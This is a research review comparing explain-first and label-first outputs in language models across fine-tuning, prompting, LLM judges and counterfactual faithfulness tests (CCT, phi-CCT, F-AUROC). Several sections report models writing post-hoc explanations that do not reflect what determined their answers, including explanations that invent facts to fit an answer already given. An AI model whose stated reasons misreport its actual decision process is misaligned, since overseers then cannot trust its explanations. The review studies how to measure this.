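Su and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the training rationales. They gave it each record with the correct label and told it to explain why the label was right, using only evidence in the record. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to output either the label alone or a rationale followed by the label. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen future patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 is perfect.

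Across 504 configurations, label-only training averaged 0.734, against 0.604 with a free-form rationale first and 0.592 with a rationale in three fixed steps. The best rationale-first configuration, at 0.698, was worse than a typical label-only one. Training on ten times as much data raised the scores of label-only models by 0.065 and those of free-form rationale models by only 0.030. The 504 configurations are not fully independent, because Su and colleagues ran each of 72 trained models with seven ways of sampling the output. Their tiny p-values therefore overstate the certainty, but the gap of 0.13 is large enough that the conclusion hardly depends on them.

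In a further experiment, they put the same free-form rationales after the label:

| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first recovered the whole loss. The label-first models scored slightly above the label-only ones, but with 853 people in the test set, these leads may be due to chance. On another measure, PR-AUC, label-first Qwen3-8B was slightly behind. This is the cleanest comparison in the literature on fine-tuning in the two orders, because the records, rationale text and base models stay the same.

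Su and colleagues attribute the loss to how GPT-5.4 produced the rationales, which it wrote already knowing the label. During training, the label follows one of these rationales. When the model makes a prediction, it has to write its own rationale without knowing the label, then predict the label from that rationale. This mismatch is another form of the exposure bias that Jang and Lukasiewicz describe. Putting the label first matches how GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales.

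The experiment supports at least half of this account. Both orders train the model to reproduce the same text, so neither the extra length of the target nor the quality of the rationales can explain the difference by itself. The rationale-first model must have done worse because the rationale came between the record and the label. That implies the label depended on the rationale, since a rationale-first model that ignored its own rationale should have done about as well as the label-first one.

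The rationale-first model's errors fit this interpretation. Su and colleagues compared the best model of each kind and counted 86 false alarms for rationale-first and 26 for label-only. For one control, the rationale-first model predicted dementia from only weak cognitive scores and general lifestyle risks. It also missed a person with diabetes, high blood pressure and depression who later developed dementia, because the record contained no explicit dementia code. Su and colleagues suggest that the rationales emphasize risk factors that are common in both groups, so learning to write them doesn't teach a model to tell the groups apart.

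The other half, that the trouble comes from the generator having known the label, remains untested here, because testing it would take rationales from a generator that hadn't seen the label. Su and colleagues offer some evidence that the rationales were good. A clinical expert rated a sample highly, and adding five worked examples with rationales to an untrained model's prompt raised its average ROC-AUC from 0.563 to 0.648. But those examples also contained records and predictions, and there was no version without the rationales, so the gain may not have come from the rationales. A check on cardiovascular disease showed a smaller drop from rationale-first training, 0.632 against 0.669, but it used a single training run of each kind and didn't include the label-first order.

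### When the generator knows the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on mathematics in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to the same 935 problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the correct answer and asked to reach it. They kept only the solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The reasoning came before the answer in both sets.

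The copy trained on the first set scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, close to the untrained model's 95.2%. The copy trained on solutions written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On AIME, a harder contest, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%. So reasoning first did not hurt accuracy on these problems when the writer had to find the answer, but it did not improve it either.

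The instruction mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer but told it to derive the solution first, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and more neutral instructions reduced it to about a point. They trace the harm to solutions that state the answer early and then argue towards it. Of the solutions written towards a known answer, 47.4% gave it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the others. Such a solution is laid out as explain-then-predict, but its content is closer to predict-then-explain. The trained model also stated its answer early more often on new problems.

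The dementia study's instructions asked GPT-5.4 to explain why a given label was right, which is the harmful kind of instruction. This makes Su and colleagues' account more plausible, but the fit is imperfect. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model picks an option without a derivation, and predicting dementia is also a choice between given options.

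### The same comparison on language tasks

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compares the orders on Chinese tasks such as detecting an author's stance and classifying topics. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo wrote the rationales, again given the correct label, and Qwen1.5 models of several sizes were trained on them. The table shows average scores over five tasks.

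| Training target | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Label and rationale as separate outputs | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Label-first training beat rationale-first training at every model size, though the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 2.9 as the models grew. To learn why writing a rationale first hurts performance, Shi and colleagues had annotators examine 400 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model was right when it answered directly and wrong when it wrote a rationale first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. These tasks often depend on one key phrase, and writing a rationale that goes through the whole passage gives the model more chances to misread something.

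Unlike in the dementia study, label-first training also did worse than label-only training. The label came before the rationale, so the rationale can't have misled it, and the cause must lie in training. Shi and colleagues point to the loss, which averages over all the words of the output. The label is a tiny part of a long output, so errors in it barely affect the loss. Camburu and colleagues met the same problem in 2018 and gave the label loss its own weight. Shi and colleagues did something similar in the last row of the table, where the model learns labels and rationales as separate outputs with separate losses. This was the only method that beat label-only training at every size. It has no generation order, because the label and the rationale never appear in the same sequence.

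A rationale after the label can improve accuracy even though the label can't rely on it. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether users' prompts were safe, with a one-sentence reason after the verdict. Using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, the reason raised balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. To find out what produced the gain, they replaced the reasons in the training data:

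| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason for another prompt, any label | 80.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

Extra length alone didn't help, but about 40% of the gain remained when the reasons came from other prompts, whatever their label. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from having varied, relevant text to learn from. The size of the gain is uncertain because halving the learning rate of the model without reasons raised its score by 1.67 points, and Alderete and colleagues didn't retrain the model with reasons the same way. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the gain was only 1.3 points, too small for them to be sure of.

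Alderete and colleagues didn't train a rationale-first version. They cite a 2024 study by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace in which putting the rationale after the label gave higher accuracy than putting it before, on every model and dataset tested. The Chinese and dementia studies ranked the two orders the same way. But all of these studies compare accuracy, and a model that labels first does better partly because a bad explanation can't change a label it has already written.

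## Prompting a language model for the explanation first or last

A researcher can reverse the order of explanation and label without fine-tuning by reversing it in the prompt's solved examples, as Siegel and colleagues did with Llama 2. Both orders then use the same weights, which removes the training differences that complicated the earlier comparisons. But the solved examples still differ between the orders, and they also affect the label.

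### Four models on reading tasks

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tried both orders on Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. They used 250 test items from each of three datasets. The first, which they wrote themselves, has statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and questions such as who hangs out with a student. The second, Adversarial HotpotQA, has questions that need facts from two paragraphs, along with two misleading paragraphs. The third is e-SNLI. Each prompt had between 6 and 32 solved examples, and the figures are averages over three or five random choices of examples.

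Each cell below gives accuracy in percent without explanations, then with the explanation first, then with the label first.

| Model | Made-up questions | Adversarial HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
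| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

On HotpotQA, all four models did better when they explained first, by 5 to 9 points. On e-SNLI, three of the four did better when they labelled first, and InstructGPT lost 17.6 points when it explained first. Only text-davinci-002 gained from explaining first on all three datasets. Ye and Durrett couldn't say why, because OpenAI hadn't published how that model differed from InstructGPT. Accuracy also varied with the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of up to 7.8 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that order matters.

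On the made-up questions, text-davinci-002 scored 14.9 points higher when it explained first than when its prompt had no explanations. It still scored 9.1 points higher than with no explanations when it gave the label before the explanation. Those 9.1 points must come from the explanations in the solved examples, which the model reads before it answers, so only the remaining 5.8 points can be due to the order. Comparing explain-first prompting with a prompt that has no explanations, as many studies do, therefore overstates the effect of order.

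Ye and Durrett also checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning it agreed with the text in the question, and consistent, meaning the model's answer followed from it. For the made-up questions, a program could check both.

| Model | Factual, explanation first | Factual, label first | Consistent, explanation first | Consistent, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2% | 64.0% | 47.2% | 81.2% |
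| GPT-3 | 59.2% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 96.4% |

All four models stated true facts more often when they explained first, but their answers followed from those facts less often. A model that has already answered can write an explanation to fit, inventing a fact if necessary. A model that explains first tends to copy real facts from the question and may then give an answer that doesn't follow from them. OPT did this on more than half of the questions, which is strong evidence that a model can explain first and still not rely on its explanation.

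The pattern didn't hold on HotpotQA. Ye and Durrett graded InstructGPT's explanations there by hand, and explaining first made them more factual (79.6% against 69.2%) and more consistent (91.2% against 82.0%). Some answers still contradicted the explanation just before them. In one case, InstructGPT wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

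Explanations that follow the label helped catch errors. They nearly always support the answer, so a wrong answer usually comes with a false statement. On the made-up questions, the factuality of InstructGPT's explanations matched the correctness of its answers 89.6% of the time with the label first, but only 66.5% with the explanation first. Ye and Durrett therefore took the most likely of the model's top five answers whose explanation contained no false statement. This raised label-first accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%, compared with 58.5% when InstructGPT explained first. The model's label still didn't rely on its explanation, but the system's final answer did, because a separate program checked the explanation before accepting the answer.

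### The same reasoning, moved after the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the practice of putting step-by-step reasoning in the solved examples. It includes a control in which the reasoning comes after the answer. If the examples helped only by getting the model to use relevant knowledge, this control should help as much as putting the reasoning first. The table gives accuracy in percent for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

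| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| MAWPS (simpler word problems) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Working out a date | 21.5 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Joining the last letters of two names | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

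Prompts with reasoning after the answer scored about the same as prompts without reasoning, and worse on the letters task. Another control replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, to test whether the model only needed more computation before answering. It also scored close to the prompt without reasoning on most tasks. On these tasks, the gain therefore depended on having words before the answer.

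The size of the gain depended strongly on the number of steps. PaLM, a larger Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 94.1% of the one-step problems in MAWPS both with and without reasoning. On the multi-step problems, reasoning raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The one-step problems left little room for improvement, which explains part of the contrast. But on CommonsenseQA, where there was room, PaLM gained only 1.8 points with reasoning and text-davinci-002 lost 6. The paper's rule of thumb is that reasoning helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and making the model larger hasn't helped much by itself. Most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with reasoning.

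Ye and Durrett give a similar reason for their mixed results. Earlier work found large gains on tasks that resembled running a program, such as adding long numbers, whereas their tasks required reading a text. In a program-like task, the model has to produce intermediate results, and writing them down lets it use them in later steps. Labeling a sentence pair "neutral" rarely requires such results.

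Since 2022, the plain prompt has stopped being a reliable baseline. *chain-of-thought in large language models*, an undated personal blog post, reran the experiment on GSM8K with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 scored about 95% and Claude about 96%, whether the examples put reasoning before the answer or left it out. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, the scores fell to 48.8% and 64.0%. The post suggests that newer models work through the steps even when the examples don't show any, so the plain prompt was probably already explain-then-predict. The figures are informal (the post gives two different scores for GPT-4.1 on the dots control), but drops of 46 and 32 points are too large for that kind of error to explain. On multi-step mathematics, then, these models still needed to write before answering. A study that finds no benefit from asking for reasoning has to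 check that the model answered directly when it wasn't asked to reason.

### Classification with quotations and key words

When the task is to choose among a few labels, recent comparisons mostly favour giving the label before the explanation, by small margins. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets. The explanations were quotations from the document, which they preferred to free text because a person can check quotations more easily. In one prompt the model gave a label and then listed the passages that supported it, and in another it listed the passages first.

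| Dataset | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotations first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, quotations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
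| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

Elbakian and Carton report that GPT-4 did significantly better when labelling first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, but they found no significant differences for Gemini. They write in their introduction that order doesn't matter, which fits their Gemini results better than their GPT-4 results.

The HealthFC result is less reliable than the other two. When GPT-4 quoted first, it failed to return a valid quotation for about 15% of the items, and the counts of right and wrong answers show that its 78.3% score covers only the other 254. The same problem removed 40% of the items from Evidence Inference, the one dataset where GPT-4 did better quoting first, so that result is no more reliable. Quotations are also a weak test of whether free-text explanations help, because they repeat text already in the model's context and can't contain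 a calculation or a fact from outside the document.

In *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) asked four models to classify the emotion in 300 Persian texts and to explain each choice by naming the five words that most influenced it. Accuracy was higher when the label came before the explanation for GPT-4o (77% against 75%), GPT-4-turbo (72% against 68%), Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 (both 65% against 62%). With 300 texts, none of these gaps is convincing alone, but all four favour labelling first.

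Mehrazar and colleagues then had the models classify each text again from only the five words they had chosen. In one text, the writer longs to be absorbed in great books and to look up and see snow falling. GPT-4o labelled it happiness and chose words including "enthusiasm", "good" and "engaged". It gave the same label from those words alone, but switched to sadness when a placeholder replaced them in the text. Across all the texts, GPT-4o changed its label 22% of the time when given only words it had chosen after labelling, and 36% of the time when it had chosen them before. GPT-4-turbo and Llama had gaps of about 13 percentage points in the same direction, while DeepSeek's two rates were nearly equal.

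Mehrazar and colleagues read this as greater faithfulness when the label comes first. That seems right if faithfulness means that the chosen words are enough to reproduce the label. But a model that already has its label can choose words that fit it, whereas a model that lists words first has to predict which ones will matter. The test also measures how the label depends on words in the input, not on the generated list, so we still don't know whether the list shaped the label in the explain-first prompt.

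### Stating the result and then justifying it

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Findings of ACL 2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues argue that models should state their conclusion first and then defend it, as lawyers and military officers do. They tested a prompt of this kind on four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about contracts, hearsay, medical research and financial news. The prompt averaged 83.9% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for chain of thought and 80.9% for a prompt that asked only for the answer.

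Chain of thought did worse than answering directly on these tasks, but the results do not show that putting the answer first caused the 5.3-point gain. The template has four parts: an answer preview, key facts, an analysis and a conclusion that ends with the final answer. The model therefore answers twice, and if the last answer is the one scored, this is explain-then-predict with a draft answer at the start. The ablations fit that reading, since removing the instruction to put the answer first and last lowered performance by 5.1 points, while removing the separate conclusion lowered it by 22.5.

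Removing all the instructions about presentation cut average accuracy to 51.0%, and accuracy on financial news to 35.1%. The second figure is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so many responses may have lacked an answer that the scoring could find. If so, the ablations measure formatting as much as reasoning. One of the four models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason at length before it responds. If it did so here, it wrote a good deal of text before giving its "answer first" response.

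### Scores before or after the reasons

Language models now often grade the output of other models. These graders, called judges, commonly write a critique and then give a verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this order with giving the verdict first and with giving no critique. Its judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item on a checklist. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, not with people.

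Verdict-first judging was the most accurate in five of eight settings. Compared with critique-first judging, it passed more of the answers that met the criterion but also more of those that didn't, so part of the difference comes from a more lenient judge. Its critiques supported its verdicts more often in seven of eight settings, as expected when the critique comes second.

Zhang and colleagues then used the verdicts as rewards to train small models. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the verdict-first order produced the best trained model, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it did so in four of eight. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. A stronger judge would make that mistake less often, and GPT-OSS-20B can also reason before it writes the critique or the verdict.

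Influence from a bad critique can't be the whole explanation. With the smaller judge, the verdict-first prompt did better than the verdict-only prompt in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Neither prompt puts a critique before the verdict, so the text of the critique can't have affected it. Either asking for a critique changed the verdicts in some other way, or the difference is chance, since some of the margins are within the variation between runs. The solved examples had a similar effect on text-davinci-002.

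*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-32B to score short passages of generated text from 0 to 2. The model's scores agreed more closely with those of human graders when it gave them before the explanation, though the paper doesn't quantify the difference. Scoring first also let the researchers stop generation after about 10 tokens instead of 150, since they needed only the scores.

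### From accuracy to reliance

Suppose a model gets a share $g$ of questions right only when it explains first, and a share $h$ right only when it labels first. Its accuracy differs by $g-h$ between the two orders, but its labels differ on at least $g+h$ of the questions. A difference in accuracy in either direction therefore means that the prompts changed some labels. When InstructGPT's accuracy on e-SNLI dropped from 59.4% to 41.8%, its labels must have changed for at least 17.6% of the pairs. A gain of the same size would be equally strong evidence of influence.

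Equal accuracy is much less informative, because $g$ and $h$ can be equal and large. In Xie's comparison of the two orders, models gave different answers on between a tenth and a third of the questions, and changes that cancel out would not affect accuracy. We would also expect equal accuracy if the model had settled on the label before it began to explain, which *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls post-hoc reasoning. That paper found that chain of thought improved accuracy on seven of its eight tasks, but it still truncated the reasoning to test whether the answer changed as the reasoning progressed.

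A model that has already determined its label might still rely on its explanation. If it writes the label into the explanation and then recovers it from there, as Kumar and Talukdar suspected of explanation-only pipelines, its accuracy would be the same whether the explanation came first or last.

A gain in accuracy supports the stronger conclusion that the text before the answer helped, as long as the comparison controls for the solved examples. The model still may not have followed its stated reasons. On the coin task, a model that used only the last recorded state of the coin would gain as much as one that followed every step. The control with reasoning after the answer rules out the idea that the solved examples alone produce the gain by helping the model recall knowledge. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the model's own words do this when they come before the answer.

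*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses two tests. The first compares accuracy with and without reasoning, using the same solved examples but removing their reasoning for the no-reasoning condition. The second alters the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and dataset, either replacing it with an ellipsis or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. The study concludes from both tests that models often reason post hoc on its tasks.

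## Do explanations mention what changed the label?

Accuracy figures can show that reversing the order changed some labels, but they don't measure whether the explanations are faithful. Testing faithfulness in either order requires knowing something that determined the label. One way to know is to insert a word into the input and see whether the label changes. If it does, the insertion caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the word.

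### Inserting a word

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues turned this idea into the counterfactual test, which Siegel and colleagues revised a year later. The original test has four steps:

1. Have the model label an input and explain the label.
2. Insert a word into the input and run the model again from scratch.
3. If the label has changed, search the new explanation for the inserted word.
4. If the word is missing, count the explanation as unfaithful.

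The unfaithfulness rate is the share of flips, meaning insertions that change the label, for which the explanation omits the inserted word.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In one, a teacher in a museum warns her students to be quiet, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model predicted neutral with certainty. When "exultantly" was added before "enjoy", it gave contradiction a probability of 97.2%. Its explanation, that being told to be quiet contradicts the idea of the students "exultantly enjoying" the trip, passes the test because it contains the added word.

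In the other example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model put neutral at 99.8%. When the building became a "greyish building", the model put entailment at 93.8%, explaining that sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors". This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the label. In the original run, the model had also cited the sweeping but concluded that the man might be indoors. The building's color seems irrelevant to where the man is, but the test only requires the model to report its reasons, even if they are bad ones.

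An explanation that fails the test isn't always false. As *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* notes, Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that an inserted word might shift the model's focus to another part of the input. "Greyish" could have made the model give more weight to the sweeping, in which case the explanation would describe the last step accurately but leave out what triggered it.

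### The trick of repeating the input

A model can get an unfaithfulness rate of 0% on this test by repeating the entire input as its explanation, because the inserted word is then always present. But a reader learns nothing about which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a useful explanation must also leave out the words that had no effect.

They also saw a problem in that the test counts only whether the label changes, not how much its probability moves. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a flip, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although the second has a far larger effect.

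Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), gives every insertion an impact score. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's label probabilities before and after the insertion, the impact is the total variation distance,

$$I=\tfrac12\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

which runs from 0 to 1. In the example where "joyous" raised the probability of contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%, the other two labels together lost what contradiction gained, so the impact is about 0.71. The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between impact and whether the explanation mentions the word:

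$$\text{CCT}=\frac{\bar I_{\text{mentioned}}-\bar I_{\text{unmentioned}}}{s_I}\sqrt{m(1-m)}.$$

Here $\bar I$ is the average impact in each group, $s_I$ is the standard deviation of all impacts, and $m$ is the share of insertions that the explanations mention. A score of 0 means that mentions are uncorrelated with impact.

In 2025, Siegel and colleagues simplified this by setting the impact to 1 if the label flips and 0 otherwise. The result is the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and they call this version the phi-CCT. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions with these results:

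| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Label stays | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The explanations mention the word in 12 of the 20 flips, a mention rate of 0.60. Of the 28 words they mention, 12 flipped the label, an average impact of 0.43. Of the 72 they omit, 8 did, an average of 0.11. Phi is the difference between these averages, 0.32, times the standard deviation of mentions, $\sqrt{0.28\times0.72}\approx0.45$, divided by the standard deviation of flips, $\sqrt{0.20\times0.80}=0.4$, which gives about 0.36.

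Now suppose a wordier model mentions the word in all 20 flips and in 76 of the other 80 cases. The original test gives it a perfect 1.00. But the 96 mentioned words have an average impact of only 0.21, and only four words are unmentioned, so phi falls to 0.10. If the model mentioned all 100 words, phi would be undefined because there would be no unmentioned group.

Siegel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the mentions are statistically independent of the impacts, a model can still get the maximum score on the original test, but its expected score on either correlational version is at most 0.

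### Llama 2 in both orders

In the 2024 study, Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three sizes of Llama 2, in both orders, on three datasets, e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. ComVE consists of pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense. They inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, trying 20 words at each of four positions in each input. They then used a chat version of Llama 2 to select the most sensible fifth of the results. The models being tested always took the most likely next token, so that random variation in their output wouldn't look like an effect of the insertion.

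The accuracies below are for the unaltered inputs.

| Dataset | Size | Accuracy, label first | Accuracy, explanation first | CCT, label first | CCT, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 7B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| e-SNLI | 13B | 67.1% | 55.5% | 0.227 | 0.189 |
| e-SNLI | 70B | 85.5% | 74.9% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 7B | 54.1% | 55.2% | 0.047 | 0.065 |
| ECQA | 13B | 68.0% | 71.4% | 0.055 | 0.036 |
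| ECQA | 70B | 79.7% | 77.8% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 7B | 55.2% | 52.4% | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| ComVE | 13B | 75.6% | 75.8% | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| ComVE | 70B | 97.7% | 98.5% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

On e-SNLI, the label-first order has the higher CCT at every size. It is also 10 to 12 points more accurate, and the 2025 study found that faithfulness scores rise with accuracy, so the CCT gap may partly reflect the difference in accuracy. On ComVE, the explain-first order has the higher CCT at every size. Accuracy can't explain that gap, because the two orders are within three points of each other in accuracy.

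The ECQA scores are all so close to zero that the order hardly matters. ECQA's human explanations are long because they also refute the wrong answers, and the models imitated them by repeating much of the question. The models' explanations therefore mentioned most inserted words, whether or not they had any effect. This made ECQA's unfaithfulness rates on the original test misleadingly low, at 24.1% to 31.7%, the lowest of the three datasets. The rates on ComVE were 69.2% to 82.0%, although the 70B model's mentions were more informative there than on ECQA.

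The two tests mostly agree about order. On the original test, label-first explanations were also more faithful on e-SNLI at every size, and explain-first explanations were more faithful on ComVE. Since both orders use the same weights, the opposite results suggest neither has a general advantage, and the better order depends on the task or on the human explanations in the prompt. Siegel and colleagues warn that these example explanations may affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does.

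These scores are also very weak evidence of how much a label relies on its explanation. The highest score in the table, 0.411, belongs to a label-first model, whose label cannot rely on an explanation written after it. When the explanation comes first, an inserted word can change the label directly, or it can change the explanation, which then changes the label. If "greyish" had led Qwen to write a different sentence about the sweeping, and the label had followed from that sentence, the label would rely heavily on the explanation. The explanation would still fail the test because it omits "greyish". An explanation can also pass when the model ignored it in choosing the label, if the word affected the explanation and the label separately.

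The method also has narrower limits. It inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, doesn't recognize synonyms, and accepts an illogical explanation as long as it contains the inserted word.

### When flips are rare

In their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 41 were instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, and 34 were pretrained models that only continue text. The researchers made 20,000 insertions per dataset and kept only the most natural 5% of candidates, because many in the top 20% still read badly. They ran each instruction-tuned model under 20 combinations of prompt settings, which varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, whether the solved examples included human explanations, and how long an explanation the prompt requested.

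Most insertions had little effect on the label, and this turned out to be a problem for the correlational tests. In the example with 100 insertions, the explanations mention 60% of the words that flip the label and 20% of the others. If those two rates stay the same and only the share of flips changes, phi changes too:

| Share of insertions that flip the label | Phi |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
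| 1% | 0.10 |

The explanations are equally informative in all three rows. When few insertions change the answer, explanations that mention a fifth of the harmless words mention far more of them than of the words that mattered. A needless mention then lowers the correlation more than an omission does. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer, and prompts that asked for concise explanations scored better than prompts that asked for comprehensive ones.

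This affects the Llama 2 comparison, because an order that produced fewer flips would have a lower correlation even if its explanations mentioned the words just as often. In the example, reducing the share of flips from 20% to 10% lowers the correlation by 0.08, not much less than the 70B model's gap of 0.107 between the orders on e-SNLI.

Siegel and colleagues propose another measure, F-AUROC, that doesn't depend on how common flips are. They treat the explanation as a classifier that marks each inserted word as important or unimportant. For each of five length instructions, they plot the mention rate among non-flips against the mention rate among flips, then take the area under the curve that encloses the five points. An area of 0.5 means that the mentions are uninformative, and 1 is perfect. If the two models in the worked example were one model under a concise and a comprehensive prompt,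 its points would be (0.20, 0.60) and (0.95, 1.00), and the area would be 0.71. The concise point alone would give 0.70, so including the comprehensive prompt would raise the score by only 0.01.

### Why explaining first gives more extreme probabilities

The 2025 study found that when models explained first, they were more confident in their labels and fewer insertions had an intermediate impact. In this order, the label probabilities are conditional on the explanation, so a model that has just explained why a hypothesis is neutral is very likely to write "neutral" next.

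Explaining first can hide or magnify a small change in the model's label probabilities. Suppose that, before writing any explanation, a model gives neutral a probability of 0.70, and an inserted word lowers this to 0.60. In the label-first order, the impact is 0.10. In the explain-first order, the model may argue for neutral both times, because it always takes the most likely continuation, and then give neutral a probability near 1 both times, so the impact is almost zero. But if the insertion lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, the model may switch to arguing for another label, which makes the impact close to 1.

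The CCT uses the size of each impact, so a gap between the orders can reflect this change in the distribution as well as a difference in the explanations. The phi-CCT uses only flips, so the change affects it less. Over all the settings in the 2025 study, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%, so the probabilities evidently add little to the average score. They are also hard to obtain in the explain-first order, because the label's position varies between responses, and companies that sell access to their models don't always disclose them.

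The model's label probabilities are more extreme after it writes an explanation than before, which is some evidence that the label depends on the explanation. But they would look much the same if the explanation only reflected a decision the model had already made.

### Larger models

All the measures in the 2025 study improved with accuracy, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. F-AUROC had the strongest relationship with accuracy, which Siegel and colleagues take as a sign that it is less noisy than the others. They could apply it to commercial models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, because it doesn't need probabilities. Instruction tuning let them control the length of explanations but didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning the words that mattered and omitting the ones that didn't.

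A different kind of test gives similar results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success rate.

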